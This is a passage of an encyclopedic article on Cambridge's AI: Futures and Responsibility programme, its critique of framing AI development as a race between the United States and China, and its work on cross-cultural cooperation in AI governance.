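# The AI: Futures and Responsibility programme at Cambridge, 2019 to 2021

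## How the programme began and who worked in it

AI: Futures and Responsibility, or AI:FAR, is a research programme at the University of Cambridge on the long-term effects of artificial intelligence and how people might steer them. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh directs it. Its researchers come mainly from two Cambridge centres, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI) and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). Most of their writing is on AI ethics, the study of what is right and wrong in how people build and use AI, or on AI governance, the laws, standards, institutions and informal norms that shape what gets built and how people use it.

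The programme is best known for three early lines of work: an argument against describing AI development as a race, a 2020 paper with Chinese co-authors on cooperation across cultures, and a report on how outsiders could check AI developers' claims. Some of this work predates the programme, and some was done with other institutions.

### The two parent centres

CSER is the older of the two. Its researchers study threats that could cause human extinction or the collapse of civilisation, and its main subjects include AI, biological risks and environmental risks. Ó hÉigeartaigh, whose doctorate is in genomics, was its founding Executive Director. Before that, according to CFI, he managed an Oxford programme on the impacts of future technology from 2011 to 2014.

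CFI grew partly out of CSER. In December 2015 CSER's *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence* (2015) announced a £10 million grant from the Leverhulme Trust, a British research funder, for a new centre on the future of AI. Ó hÉigeartaigh helped to develop the proposal, which came from staff at CSER and at CRASSH, Cambridge's research centre for the humanities and social sciences. The new centre was to be independent. His notice of the award, *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center at Cambridge* (2015), named the philosopher Huw Price and the machine learning researcher Zoubin Ghahramani as the centre's Cambridge leaders, with partner groups at Oxford, Imperial College London and Berkeley.

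CFI opened in October 2016 with ten years of core funding, according to Price's *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence*. When Price wrote, the centre was made up of ten separate projects, on subjects ranging from aligning AI with human values to AI and democracy. Two early projects, both listed in CFI's *Completed Projects*, look like forerunners of AI:FAR. One, on policy and responsible innovation, was about how technologists and policymakers could work together. The other, on horizon-scanning, tried to map possible AI breakthroughs and their social consequences. Both subjects return in AI:FAR's research themes, so it is a fair guess that the programme grew out of these projects, though no known document records the change.

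### When the programme started

No known source gives a founding date either. The earliest dated evidence is three screenshots on AI:FAR's *Research themes* page, whose file names are stamped within ten minutes of one another on the afternoon of 20 November 2020. The page itself may have gone up later, but its text also fits the end of 2020. It presents a conference of that year as recent work and lists an article on the pandemic as still under review.

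The first firm dates are from spring 2021. On 6 April, CSER's *Meet the Researcher* (2021), an interview with the AI policy researcher Jess Whittlestone, listed ai-far.org as the website of the "AI:Futures and Responsibility group". On 4 May, seven researchers signed *Comment on the EU's world-first AI regulation* (2021) as "the AI:FAR team".

The sources from before November 2020 do not mention AI:FAR. The name is absent from CSER's report of February 2020, which covers several of the same people, and from CSER (2020), the report for May to September of that year. In June 2020, five of the programme's later seven members and the AI researcher José Hernández-Orallo answered a European Commission consultation. Their *Response to the European Commission's consultation on AI* (2020) describes them only as academic researchers on AI. This is weak evidence that the name did not yet exist, because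 these researchers did not always use it once they had it. Much the same group wrote to the Commission again in August 2021, when the name was certainly in use, but *Submission of Feedback to the European Commission's Proposal for a Regulation* (Clarke, Whittlestone and colleagues, 2021) identifies them by their centres and universities.

The name, then, was in use by April 2021 and probably by November 2020. Nothing places it in 2019, and nothing rules that out.

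The programme most likely took shape in 2020. Whittlestone took a post at CFI in 2018 and had moved to one at CSER by September 2020, and two more of the seven, John Burden and Matthijs Maas, joined CSER in the same few months. CFI's archive also shows that three of its original project leaders finished in March 2020, which suggests that the centre was closing its first round of projects around then. The 2019 work now associated with the programme is its members' earlier work.

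### Between two centres, and on whose money

CFI's page for AI: Futures and Responsibility (AI:FAR) presents it as one of the centre's own programmes. The AI:FAR site describes it as a collaboration between CFI and CSER, and a 2025 biography of Ó hÉigeartaigh from SCAI, a Singapore conference on AI, calls it "a joint programme". These descriptions are compatible because CFI gave the programme a place in its structure, while much of the staff held CSER posts. Whittlestone said in a CSER interview that she had worked across both centres since 2018. This overlap makes it hard to define AI:FAR's output precisely, since the same paper can appear in either centre's list as well as the programme's.

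The programme's funding is just as hard to separate from that of the centres. There is no known budget for AI:FAR itself in these years, only grants to the centres and to individuals. CFI had Leverhulme funding. CSER had a five-year grant from the Isaac Newton Trust, matched by philanthropists and foundations, for its research from 2019 to 2024. In early 2020 CSER was also recruiting for up to three research associate posts and one senior post on a grant that ran to August 2024. Whittlestone arrived as a Senior Research Associate within months, which matches the senior post, but CSER did not say which grant funded her position.

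Of the later team's members, Burden has the most direct link to an earlier grant. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that funds work on AI risk, recommended $220,000 for a project that Hernández-Orallo led at Cambridge, *Paradigms of Artificial General Intelligence and Their Associated Risks*. The project studied whether more general AI systems, which can handle many kinds of task, pose different dangers from specialised ones. Hernández-Orallo and Ó hÉigeartaigh hired Burden as its postdoctoral researcher.

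### Aims, and danger short of human-level AI

The programme's stated aim is to make the long-term impacts of AI "safe and beneficial for humanity". AI:FAR divides this into three tasks: understanding how AI might have lasting or extreme effects, finding measures likely to help across many possible futures, and working with governments, companies and others to get those measures adopted. The second task shapes the work most, because a policy that helps in only one future is a poor choice if nobody can say which future is coming.

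CFI lists four strands of research under the programme. AI:FAR shares one, the Global Politics of AI project, with CFI's programme on AI narratives and justice. The other three are broader themes. Futures and foresight is about anticipating what AI will be able to do. One example is *Canaries in Technology Mines*, by Carla Zoe Cremer and Whittlestone, which looked for milestones that would give early warning of a breakthrough and won the best paper award at a 2020 workshop. Governance, ethics and responsible innovation covers principles, national and international rules, and building a cooperative community across borders. Safety, security and risk covers hazards from both present systems and stronger future ones.

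Hernández-Orallo, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Whittlestone and two colleagues asked whether safety researchers were studying the right kinds of AI. They used a large archive of papers and media documents to compare the kinds of AI covered by safety research with those covered by AI research in general. According to the abstract that CSER printed, they found that safety research leaned heavily towards a few approaches and did too little to anticipate what might come next.

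Whittlestone's comments in the 2021 interview give a good idea of how the group thought about risk. She said that most worry about AI's long-term impact concerned a single scenario, in which AI equals or surpasses human intelligence and people lose control of their future to it. She thought this scenario worth preparing for but too narrow a focus, because AI well short of that level could still have extreme effects on society. She had already worked on the idea in 2019 with Ross Gruetzemacher, a visiting researcher at CSER. Their paper distinguished AI that changes society about as much as electricity or the combustion engine did from AI that changes it as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. AI could meet either definition without matching human abilities in every area.

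In her account, the danger is that technology advances faster than institutions adapt, and that developers know more about their systems than the governments that are supposed to oversee them. A government that waits for each problem to appear will therefore act when the harm is already large. The harm may have no obvious victim. Clarke and colleagues gave the example of AI-generated fake content that does not directly harm any one reader but lowers general trust in scientific information, with serious results later.

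In the interview, Whittlestone argues persuasively that human-level intelligence is the wrong threshold for concern. Her case on existential risk is much less complete, because she does not explain the further steps that would lead from eroded trust or badly adapted institutions to the collapse of civilisation. She was open about this, saying that researchers and policymakers still lacked a clear picture of which scenarios mattered most and that she was working with Sam Clarke, another researcher in the group's circle, to map them. Someone who thinks loss of control to a superintelligence is the main danger could accept everything she said and still put most of the effort into that problem. Settling the matter would require some estimate of how likely and how bad each path is, and in 2021 the mapping had not got that far.

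She was also working on two other projects. One examined products that might emerge in five to ten years from techniques already being heavily researched, on the theory that this was soon enough to foresee but left time to prepare. The other sought ways to include the wider public in discussions about what kind of future people want from AI, which had mostly taken place among experts.

### The team in May 2021

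The best record of the membership is the comment on the EU regulation, which lists Whittlestone, Haydn Belfield, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Maas, Alexa Hagerty, Burden and Shahar Avin. Few of them had trained in computer science. Whittlestone had a doctorate in behavioural science and had spent a year working part-time for the Behavioural Insights Team, which advises the British government. There she noticed that officials were keen to use machine learning but didn't really understand what it could do. She was the programme's Deputy Director at some point before she left Cambridge, according to *Dr Jess Whittlestone*, a profile by the university's Centre for Science and Policy.

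Belfield was a research associate and academic project manager at CSER. Avin, also at CSER, was developing *Intelligence Rising*, a role-play exercise in which participants act out scenarios of AI's future. Maas, who had a background in law and a doctorate from Copenhagen, studied how international rules might keep up with destabilising technologies such as military AI. Burden, the computer scientist among the newcomers, worked on measuring how capable and general an AI system is. Hagerty, an anthropologist, ran six months of discussions and small workshops with people in industry about responsible innovation. She also set up a project, supported by the innovation charity Nesta, on how the public sees software said to read emotions.

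The team was larger than the seven, who wrote in their comment that it "includes" them. Hernández-Orallo, who held posts in Valencia and at CFI, is not on the list, although he co-wrote a good part of the early technical work.

Whittlestone left CFI in 2021 and later became Head of AI Policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank on extreme risks. Ó hÉigeartaigh still leads the programme, and CFI now lists Burden as a programme co-director, Belfield as a research fellow and Maas as an associate fellow.

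### A pandemic article and a study of benchmarks

Covid-19 gave the group an early chance to work on an urgent problem. In 2020 Asaf Tzachor, Whittlestone, Lalitha Sundaram and Ó hÉigeartaigh published an article in *Nature Machine Intelligence* on the use of AI in the crisis. They accepted that AI tools could help save lives, but worried that a health service adopting a tool in a hurry would have less time to find out whether it was safe or fair. They called for "ethics with urgency", meaning ways of doing the ethical work quickly enough to be of use, rather than setting ethics aside or delaying the tools. A CSER briefing note from the same months raised similar concerns about the contact-tracing app of Britain's National Health Service.

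In 2020 Ó hÉigeartaigh also joined the Global Partnership on AI, an international policy body that brings governments and experts together, and sat on the steering committee of its subgroup on AI and pandemic response. The subgroup produced a report, dated November 2020, for the partnership's Montreal summit.

In *The Scientometrics of AI Benchmarks*, also from 2020, Hernández-Orallo, Ó hÉigeartaigh and two co-authors used benchmark results to study who was behind the progress on each test and how those people and institutions worked together. A benchmark is a standard test on which researchers compare their systems, such as ImageNet, where the task is to recognise what is in a photograph. People usually read the results as a record of what machines can do. The four researchers presented the study at a workshop on measuring AI progress that Ó hÉigeartaigh had helped to organise.

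A government that wants to keep track of AI needs to know which groups are advancing the field and how far benchmark scores have risen. Whittlestone thought governments lacked this kind of knowledge. By the autumn of 2021 there was a new paper on AI benchmarks and another on how governments might monitor AI development (CSER, 2022).

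## The argument against calling AI development a race

The argument against calling AI development a race is older than the programme. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Stephen Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) examined the growing habit of describing it that way and the harm this might do. They dated the paper November 2017, three years before the first trace of the name AI:FAR, and it shared the best paper award at a 2018 conference on AI, ethics and society. According to CSER's *Best Paper Award*, Cave was then Executive Director of CFI and Ó hÉigeartaigh was Executive Director of CSER. These two centres later ran the programme, and members of AI:FAR have returned to the subject several times since.

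### Whether there is a race, and whether to speak of one

In this debate, a strategic advantage is a lead in AI that its holder can turn into power over others, but people differ widely on how much power they mean. Some mean better weapons, a stronger economy and more influence over technical standards. Others mean what *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) calls a decisive strategic advantage, where whoever controls the most capable systems can take control of everyone else, for instance by overwhelming them militarily. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh meant the broad sense, since they noted that people used race rhetoric in military settings and well outside them. The ambiguity matters because evidence that countries compete over AI in the ordinary way is easy to find, but it does not show that anyone is trying to use AI to take control of the world.

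Their paper makes both a factual claim and a normative one. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh accepted that the race rhetoric reflected real changes. Companies were competing for a limited pool of talented researchers, and China had announced ambitious goals for global leadership in a 2017 plan whose English translation is disputed. In a 2019 talk, *AGI: Racing and cooperating*, Ó hÉigeartaigh divided the supposed race into many competitions, including those over research talent, business uses and emerging markets, and acknowledged that competition can drive innovation.

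The normative claim is that people should be wary of calling AI development a race because of what doing so may cause. This could be right even if the factual claim were wrong, since two countries might really be racing and it might still be unwise for their leaders to keep saying so.

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh considered the risks of the race narrative as well as those of an actual race. The narrative alone can do damage if people act on it. A minister who believes the country is in a race will tend to see a safety rule as lost time, and foreign officials who hear that minister may decide to hurry too. An actual race adds direct incentives to cut corners on safety and governance, and makes conflict more likely.

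In a 2019 talk, Ó hÉigeartaigh listed the concentration of power among the dangers of winning an AI race. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the case for racing defeats itself, and that the danger might begin before anyone wins. If superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, really would give its owner a decisive military advantage, a rival state that wants to survive has a strong reason to attack before the leader builds it. They add that a race would make loss of control over the AI more likely and would undermine liberal democracy.

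Avin's role-play exercise, *Intelligence Rising*, often ended in much this way. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), which Avin co-wrote, draws on 43 games. The organisers became more worried about war as they ran more games. Players who had fallen behind frequently started a conflict to stop an adversary from locking in its power and values, which ruined some very strong safety efforts. Players acting as the Chinese government were at least as careful about safety as those acting as the US government, while those running AI companies tended to be the least responsible. Because the players were role-playing, the games are better evidence of how participants imagine a race than of how a real one would go.

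Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh looked briefly for other ways to describe the rush to develop powerful AI, ones that would encourage collaboration and responsible progress. They also discussed how AI researchers could respond, since researchers had some leverage while companies were competing hard to hire them.

### How a race could make AI less safe

The claim about cutting corners has a simple mathematical version. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled a contest between teams to build the first powerful AI. They wrote it at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and thanked Ó hÉigeartaigh, who worked at Oxford at the time, for helpful discussions. The model uses these quantities:

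- *n* is the number of teams.
- *c* is a team's capability, a random number between 0 and a maximum called *μ*. When μ is large, skill mostly decides who wins. When μ is small, a team can gain a lot by taking risks.
- *s* is the level of safety that a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- *e* is enmity, from 0 to 1, which measures how much a team minds losing to another.

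Each team's score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins, so every precaution slows a team down. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 1 − *e* if another team's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. When *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, μ and *e* are both 1, and nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. Both teams start at complete safety with a 50% chance of winning. If one team lowers *s* by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by about 0.01. Because winning is worth 1 and losing 0, it gains about 0.01. It also loses 0.005, because disaster becomes 0.01 more likely in the half of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain is larger than the loss, so lowering *s* is worthwhile, and the same reasoning applies to the other team.

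Both teams keep cutting safety until the benefit and harm of a further cut are equal, which happens at *s* = μ/(*en*), here one half. The winner's AI now causes a disaster half the time. Neither team is more likely to win than at the start, because both have cut safety by the same amount.

With five teams instead of two, the risk of disaster is 80%. With two teams and enmity at 0.5, *s* comes out at 1 and the risk disappears, but only as long as the teams know nothing about capabilities. For two teams with μ at 1, the formulas give these risks of disaster:

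| What each team knows | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 56% |
| Everybody's capability | 67% | 42% |

Information makes things worse here because a team that knows it is weak, or sees a rival close behind, has more reason to gamble.

The model's result depends mainly on two assumptions. The first is that safety work always slows a team down. If that work also made an AI system more useful, or if customers refused to buy unsafe systems, much of the pressure to cut it would go away. The second is that only one team can win and the others are worse off for losing. The teams also have no regulator and no way to make a binding agreement. The 50% figure comes from numbers picked for illustration, so it is not a forecast. The model does show that sensible teams can end up taking a risk that none of them wanted.

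Race framing would enter the model through *e*, the enmity between teams. If leaders describe a rival's success as a catastrophe, and come to believe it, they will accept more danger to prevent it. Armstrong and colleagues left out values of *e* above 1, where a team would prefer disaster to a rival's victory, but such values may be plausible. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, quote a warning from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control rather than lag behind a rival. Wang, who was the head of Scale AI, had bought a newspaper advertisement telling President Trump that America must win the "AI War". Because enmity is an input to the model, the mathematics can't show whether words raise it, or by how much.

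### The case for race framing

People who talk of a race generally think they are describing a real rivalry in which the side that falls behind will suffer. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, made this case to the US Senate in 2018. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026), he spoke of "a real strategic and competitive threat" from Chinese technology companies. He warned that if the United States restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition, it would fall behind competitors working under different rules.

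In 2018 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, carried *The Algorithms of August*, an article that opened by flatly predicting an AI arms race. The article predicted many races between many countries, however, because AI is general-purpose software whose civilian and military uses are hard to separate.

By July 2025 the race was official US policy, and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan begins with the statement that "the United States is in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. Digital Watch's *AI race shows diverging paths for China and the US* reported officials' argument that dominance brings economic, military and geopolitical advantages. To that end, the plan calls for fewer regulatory barriers, faster building of AI infrastructure, pressure against state AI laws and more government buying, especially by the Department of Defense. The security analyst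 Dmitri Alperovitch, quoted in the *Washington Examiner*'s *The US-China AI war heats up* (2026), predicted that whoever had the strongest models and computing infrastructure would probably win both the race and the century.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the argument that is hardest for a safety researcher to dismiss. He wrote in 2024 that a healthy lead would let the United States slow down at the dangerous moment and spend the time on safety. The race model partly supports this argument. When all teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's level of safety rises with the size of its lead until safety is complete.

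On any of these views, changing the vocabulary seems irrelevant. Chinese and American companies will keep competing whatever Cambridge academics call it, and a government that refuses to use the word "race" may prepare less well.

Critics mostly accept that the rivalry exists but dispute what follows from it. *Killer Apps* (2019), published by the same Washington think tank seven months after its arms race article, rejected the idea that each country's real danger was falling behind, and argued that the race narrative brought significant new risks. Contributors to Lawfare, a website on law and national security, point out that, unlike a race, competition in AI has no finish line. They add that knowledge about AI leaks and that others copy it quickly. If they are right, falling behind is less dangerous because a country can catch up, but it is also harder to keep a lead and use it for safety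 later, as Aschenbrenner proposed. Rendall and colleagues object that his plan depends on a government using its lead this way, and they see little sign that the Trump administration would.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that racing may be warranted if one's opponent is certain to race. They think such certainty is implausible, and they argue that a country can influence whether its opponent races, through deterrence and various forms of cooperation. This is the best answer to the complaint about vocabulary, because a government's statements about its own intentions could affect an opponent that has not yet decided whether to race.

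There is some evidence that calling AI development a race has consequences, though it is stronger for American politics than for Chinese. In 2024, opponents of SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have required safety tests on powerful models, ran a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI", according to Transformer. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh had feared this kind of pressure against safety rules. Transformer also reported that at a meeting in Shanghai in the summer of 2025, a Chinese participant said that the first line of the US Action Plan made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This single remark can't establish that American talk is pushing China into a race.

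### Is China racing?

In 2018, Ó hÉigeartaigh mainly argued that calling AI development a race was risky whether or not it was accurate. By 2025, he was also arguing that the central claim behind the race talk was false. His paper *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, published in a book in 2026, examines the story that China is racing the United States to superintelligence and intends to use it to gain lasting dominance. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, he concluded that this story "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He calls the story dangerous because it could become self-fulfilling.

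He set out much of the evidence with Kristy Loke, an independent researcher on Chinese AI policy, in a 2025 article for The Wire China, *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence*. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches or outperforms people at most cognitive tasks. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke reported that most of China's influential policy advisers did not think AGI was imminent, and that the country's top leaders had not made it a national priority. The government wanted AI used widely across the economy, partly to help China move away from low-cost exports.

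Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke's strongest evidence is how the Chinese government acted after Chinese companies did well. In 2024 Zhipu and DeepSeek released models that the two researchers judged to match the Western frontier. The government then put more effort into adoption, through a policy called the AI+ Initiative, rather than funding the crash programme that might be expected of a state determined to reach AGI first. The researchers found no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project. They thought the race to AGI was between American companies, which were using China as the justification.

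Reporting from 2026 mostly supports this argument. An article in Transformer found no reference to AGI or superintelligence in China's AI+ plan, and no concerted move by the government to centralise computing power, which a serious state effort would need. The funding gap also supports it, since Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. But the article is not an independent check, because it draws heavily on a paper that its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh and two others.

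Other observers reached similar views. The Union of Concerned Scientists reported in *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI* that a Chinese expert at a dialogue in Tokyo described some interest in AGI but said it was not driving Party policy. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, titled a 2026 commentary *China is running multiple AI races*.

The main dissent comes from analysts at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They agree that China is ahead in spreading AI through its society, but insist that it "has by no means de-emphasized its state-sponsored pursuit of AGI". They say it is backing several routes at once, including large language models, brain-inspired systems and "embodied" AI that learns by acting in the physical world. China's latest five-year plan, released in March 2026, includes a line about exploring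 paths to general AI. Transformer reads the wording as cautious and uncommitted, but the line at least shows that the goal has a place in national policy. The heads of several Chinese AI companies also openly say they want to reach it.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because a country can fund research towards AGI without believing that it must get there first or that the winner will rule the world. On the public evidence, China is funding such research, but Ó hÉigeartaigh is right that the claim that it holds these beliefs lacks support. Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, also found that China was not obviously talking or behaving as if it were trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, "at any rate in public". That reservation is important, although they also note that neither country has shown the secrecy that went with the nuclear arms race.

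American policy has not always matched its slogans about winning an AI race. Trump's slogan in September 2026 was "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", yet his administration had allowed Nvidia to ship its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which is hard to reconcile with a race to superintelligence. Some of his advisers did not believe AGI was close, and for them winning meant getting the world to use American technology. In the spring of 2026 the American and Chinese governments were reportedly considering official talks on AI.

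China's limited supply of advanced chips also weakens the case that it isn't racing. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that betting everything on computing power would make little sense for Chinese labs, which have fewer advanced chips and less capital. China's restraint may therefore be partly due to scarcity, and a supporter of export controls could fairly argue that the controls are working. If Chinese labs get many more chips and the government still puts adoption first, Ó hÉigeartaigh's interpretation will be much harder to dispute.

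## Cooperation between China and the West on AI ethics and governance

Ó hÉigeartaigh, Whittlestone and colleagues argued in *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance* that China and the West could cooperate on AI without first settling their deepest differences. The paper appeared in *Philosophy & Technology* on 15 May 2020. Ó hÉigeartaigh, Whittlestone and Yang Liu, all at CFI, wrote it with Yi Zeng of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and Zhe Liu of Peking University.

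By cross-cultural cooperation they meant groups from different nations and cultures working together so that society benefits from AI. They did not want one set of rules for the whole world. They thought regions might need different standards in healthcare, for instance, because people in different cultures can see the trade-offs very differently. They thought agreement mattered most for systems that one region builds and another uses, and for military AI, where automated responses could escalate a conflict too fast for human judgement.

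### The workshop behind the paper

The paper draws on a workshop its authors held on 11 and 12 July 2019. Participants came from Cambridge and Bath in Britain, Keio in Japan, the universities of Hong Kong, Peking and Fudan, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and the China centre of the Berggruen Institute, an American think tank. They met under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people use what they hear but not reveal who said it.

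Several participants said they knew of, or had attended, workshops on the geopolitics of Chinese AI that excluded Chinese participants. Others told the organisers that people in China tend to treat the West as if it were all like the United States. The rule probably helped them speak freely, but it also means outsiders can't check these reports.

The authors acknowledged that the participants did not represent the range of views in their regions. They were most concerned about mistrust between the United States and China, but their list of participants includes no American university. Most of those present were already involved in international projects on AI ethics, so they were likely to be hopeful about cooperation. The workshop is reasonable evidence of what willing collaborators had experienced, but it provides little evidence of how officials in Washington or Beijing think.

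### Misunderstanding or disagreement

The central claim is that misunderstanding undermines trust more, relative to fundamental disagreement, than people often suppose. This is weaker than saying that misunderstanding is the main cause of distrust, and the authors did not try to measure the effect of either. They also blamed political tension and hostile rhetoric. In 2019 Kiron Skinner, the director of policy planning at the US State Department, described competition with China as "a fight with a really different civilization".

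It matters which cause is larger, because each needs a different remedy. Translation and academic exchange can correct false beliefs, but if two governments want incompatible things, understanding each other better won't bring them together and could even make them warier.

The paper's first example was data privacy. According to the paper, Chinese scholars and officials had written a good deal about the subject and regulators had begun to act, although Westerners often assume that China has lax controls because its people care less about privacy. In November 2019 the Ministry of Public Security, which had investigated 683 apps that year, banned 100 for failing to meet data privacy standards. A month later another ministry listed 41 apps that had to change how they handled data. Chinese observers tended to overlook the large differences between American and European privacy law.

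These cases show that the Chinese government restrains companies, but not that it limits its own surveillance, which is the subject of much of the Western concern. They therefore correct one mistake but leave a serious disagreement unresolved. The paper mentioned the use of AI to track the Uighur minority among the causes of mistrust, but did not return to it when discussing privacy.

Their second example, China's social credit system, is stronger because a widespread belief about it was wrong. Many people in the West believed that the government gave each of its 1.4 billion citizens a single score. Researchers they cited described separate schemes, with financial institutions issuing most of the scores and many measures aimed at fraud and local government corruption. Some components, such as blacklists, also exist in democracies. The authors still expected there to be real reasons for concern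 about the system, both then and later, and thought people would debate them better if they knew how it worked.

Third, they compared statements of principle, and warned that countries may interpret and rank the same principles differently. The Beijing AI Principles of 2019 say that AI should benefit all humankind and respect "human privacy, dignity, freedom, autonomy and rights". They also call for fairness, transparency and less discrimination, much as Western documents do. This overlap suggests that the two sides share some ethical vocabulary. It is poor evidence of how either will behave, because almost any government can endorse privacy in general. Better evidence would be what a government does when privacy conflicts with something else, such as security.

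### The translation of China's 2017 plan

The paper's most detailed example of misunderstanding is a phrase in the AI development plan that China's government issued in July 2017. According to the paper, the original said China would become "a primary AI innovation center of the world" by 2030, and some English versions changed this to "the world's primary AI innovation center". Eric Schmidt of Alphabet, Google's parent company, then presented the plan as a bid to dominate.

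The Chinese text of the State Council's plan, *新一代人工智能发展规划* (2017), uses the phrase 成为世界主要人工智能创新中心, literally "become world main AI innovation centre". Both translations are possible, because Chinese has no equivalent of "a" or "the" and 主要 can mean "main", "primary" or "major". However, the phrase doesn't include 之一, a common ending that means "one of".

Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister of China, argued for the softer reading in November 2019, on a panel with Schmidt in Beijing. In her published remarks, *傅莹在创新经济论坛上关于人工智能的发言* (2020), she said that China wanted to be one of the world's centres, not the only one. She added 之一 ("one of") in the Chinese version to make this clear. The paper took its translation from an article by Fu and reported that workshop participants had given the same wording. Fu knows the language of Chinese policy well, but she also had a diplomatic interest in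 making the plan sound modest.

Versions from 2017 point both ways:

| Source | Date | English wording |
|---|---|---|
| State Council's English summary | 20 July | "a global innovation center" |
| CGTN, a Chinese state broadcaster | 21 July | "the world's premier AI innovation center" |
| DigiChina, a translation project | 1 August | "the world's primary AI innovation center" |

The official summary, *China issues guideline on artificial intelligence development* (2017), supports the authors. But Wang's CGTN report, *China aims to build leading AI industry by 2030* (2017), used the stronger wording eleven days before DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) came out, so that wording was not just a Western translator's mistake.

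Schmidt made the remark in November 2017. According to the transcript, *Eric Schmidt Keynote Address at the Center for a New American Security* (2017), he said he had read the strategy and summed it up: China would catch up by 2020, be "better than us" by 2025 and "dominate the industries of AI" by 2030. He did not say which version he had read. In a later interview with CBS News he was a little more careful, saying China aimed to lead "and indeed dominate in some translations".

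His summary did exaggerate. The target for 2025 was to reach a world-leading level in some technologies and applications, a much weaker goal than being better than the United States. But other passages in the plan support a competitive reading, however the disputed phrase is translated. The opening lines refer to building a "first-mover advantage". The plan aims for China's AI theory, technology and applications to reach world-leading levels overall by 2030, and for the country to occupy the "commanding heights" of AI technology. A section on strategy describes AI as a new focus of international competition.

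The authors thought the plan was motivated mainly by the needs of China's economy and society. The plan's emphasis on slowing growth and an ageing population supports this view. But the plan also refers to national security and competitiveness throughout, and it does not rank these concerns against the economic and social ones.

The example shows that the choice of article in an English translation can make an ambiguous goal sound exclusive, and that a prominent American overstated the plan. It does not show that the translation caused the overstatement, or that a better one would have reassured anybody. The authors conceded that the change in wording was slight in one sense, but they thought its connotations were important.

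### Agreeing on rules without agreeing on reasons

The paper borrows two ideas for handling disagreements that would remain even if every misunderstanding were resolved. An incompletely theorized agreement, a term from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, is an agreement on a specific case or rule among people who disagree about the underlying principles. For example, two judges may rule the same way on a case while holding different theories of justice. An overlapping consensus, a term from the philosopher John Rawls, is an agreement on norms among groups that each have their own reasons for accepting them.

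Suppose two governments agree that a person must approve any strike by an AI-controlled weapon. One might support the rule because it thinks letting a machine decide to kill violates human dignity, and the other because it fears an accidental war. Their agreement is incompletely theorized if they adopt the rule and leave the reasons aside, but it is an overlapping consensus if each can justify the rule fully from its own values.

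The paper takes its example of overlapping consensus from the philosopher Charles Taylor, who discussed how different traditions could support the same human rights. Buddhism and Western philosophies differ over how much importance to give the individual, but in Taylor's view both can ground these rights. Gabbott's essay on the paper in the magazine *Noema*, *The Bumpy Road Toward Global AI Governance*, has a similar example. A researcher told her that the biggest gap between European and Chinese AI rules was the lack of a European parallel to the Confucian value of harmony. Yet the Universal Declaration of Human Rights also mentions "duties to the community", and Joseph Chan of the University of Hong Kong argues that Confucianism can support human rights.

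Pak-Hang Wong, a philosopher of technology, had objected in 2009 that norms with several different justifications risk becoming too thin to have real moral content. Johnny Søraker had acknowledged a related worry, that such agreements might be fragile. For example, two countries may both promise to protect privacy, one to safeguard individual freedom and the other to keep order in the market for data. If the police ask for access to everyone's messages, the shared promise doesn't settle whether to allow it, because the first country's reason counts against access and the second country's may not.

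The authors replied that a norm is more robust if several traditions endorse it, each for substantial reasons of its own. They agreed with Wong that an agreement would be worrying if its parties had only flimsy reasons for it, and they ruled out cases where one culture uses practical arguments to force its values on another.

This answers the worry about fragility fairly well, since a norm supported by several reasons can survive the loss of one. It answers the worry about thinness less well, because people who support a norm for sincere and well-founded reasons can still reach opposite conclusions in a hard case. The best way to limit such disagreement is to make the rules specific. "Protect privacy" leaves almost everything to interpretation, whereas a rule that a named official must approve each strike leaves much less. The authors also thought that consensus on norms and practical guidelines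 may matter much more than a global set of fundamental values.

They qualified this position near the end of the paper. They wrote that if AI systems ever become far more capable than people, designers may have to align those systems with humanity's values, which would make global consensus on values much more important and urgent. They added that designers would need ways for such systems to respect values that people do not share.

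### Whether powerful states would listen

One objection is that an understanding between academics would make no difference, because it gives the United States, China and the largest technology companies little incentive to change course. The paper answered this objection with precedents, relying on the idea of an epistemic community, a network of experts in one field whose shared understanding of a problem helps governments to coordinate.

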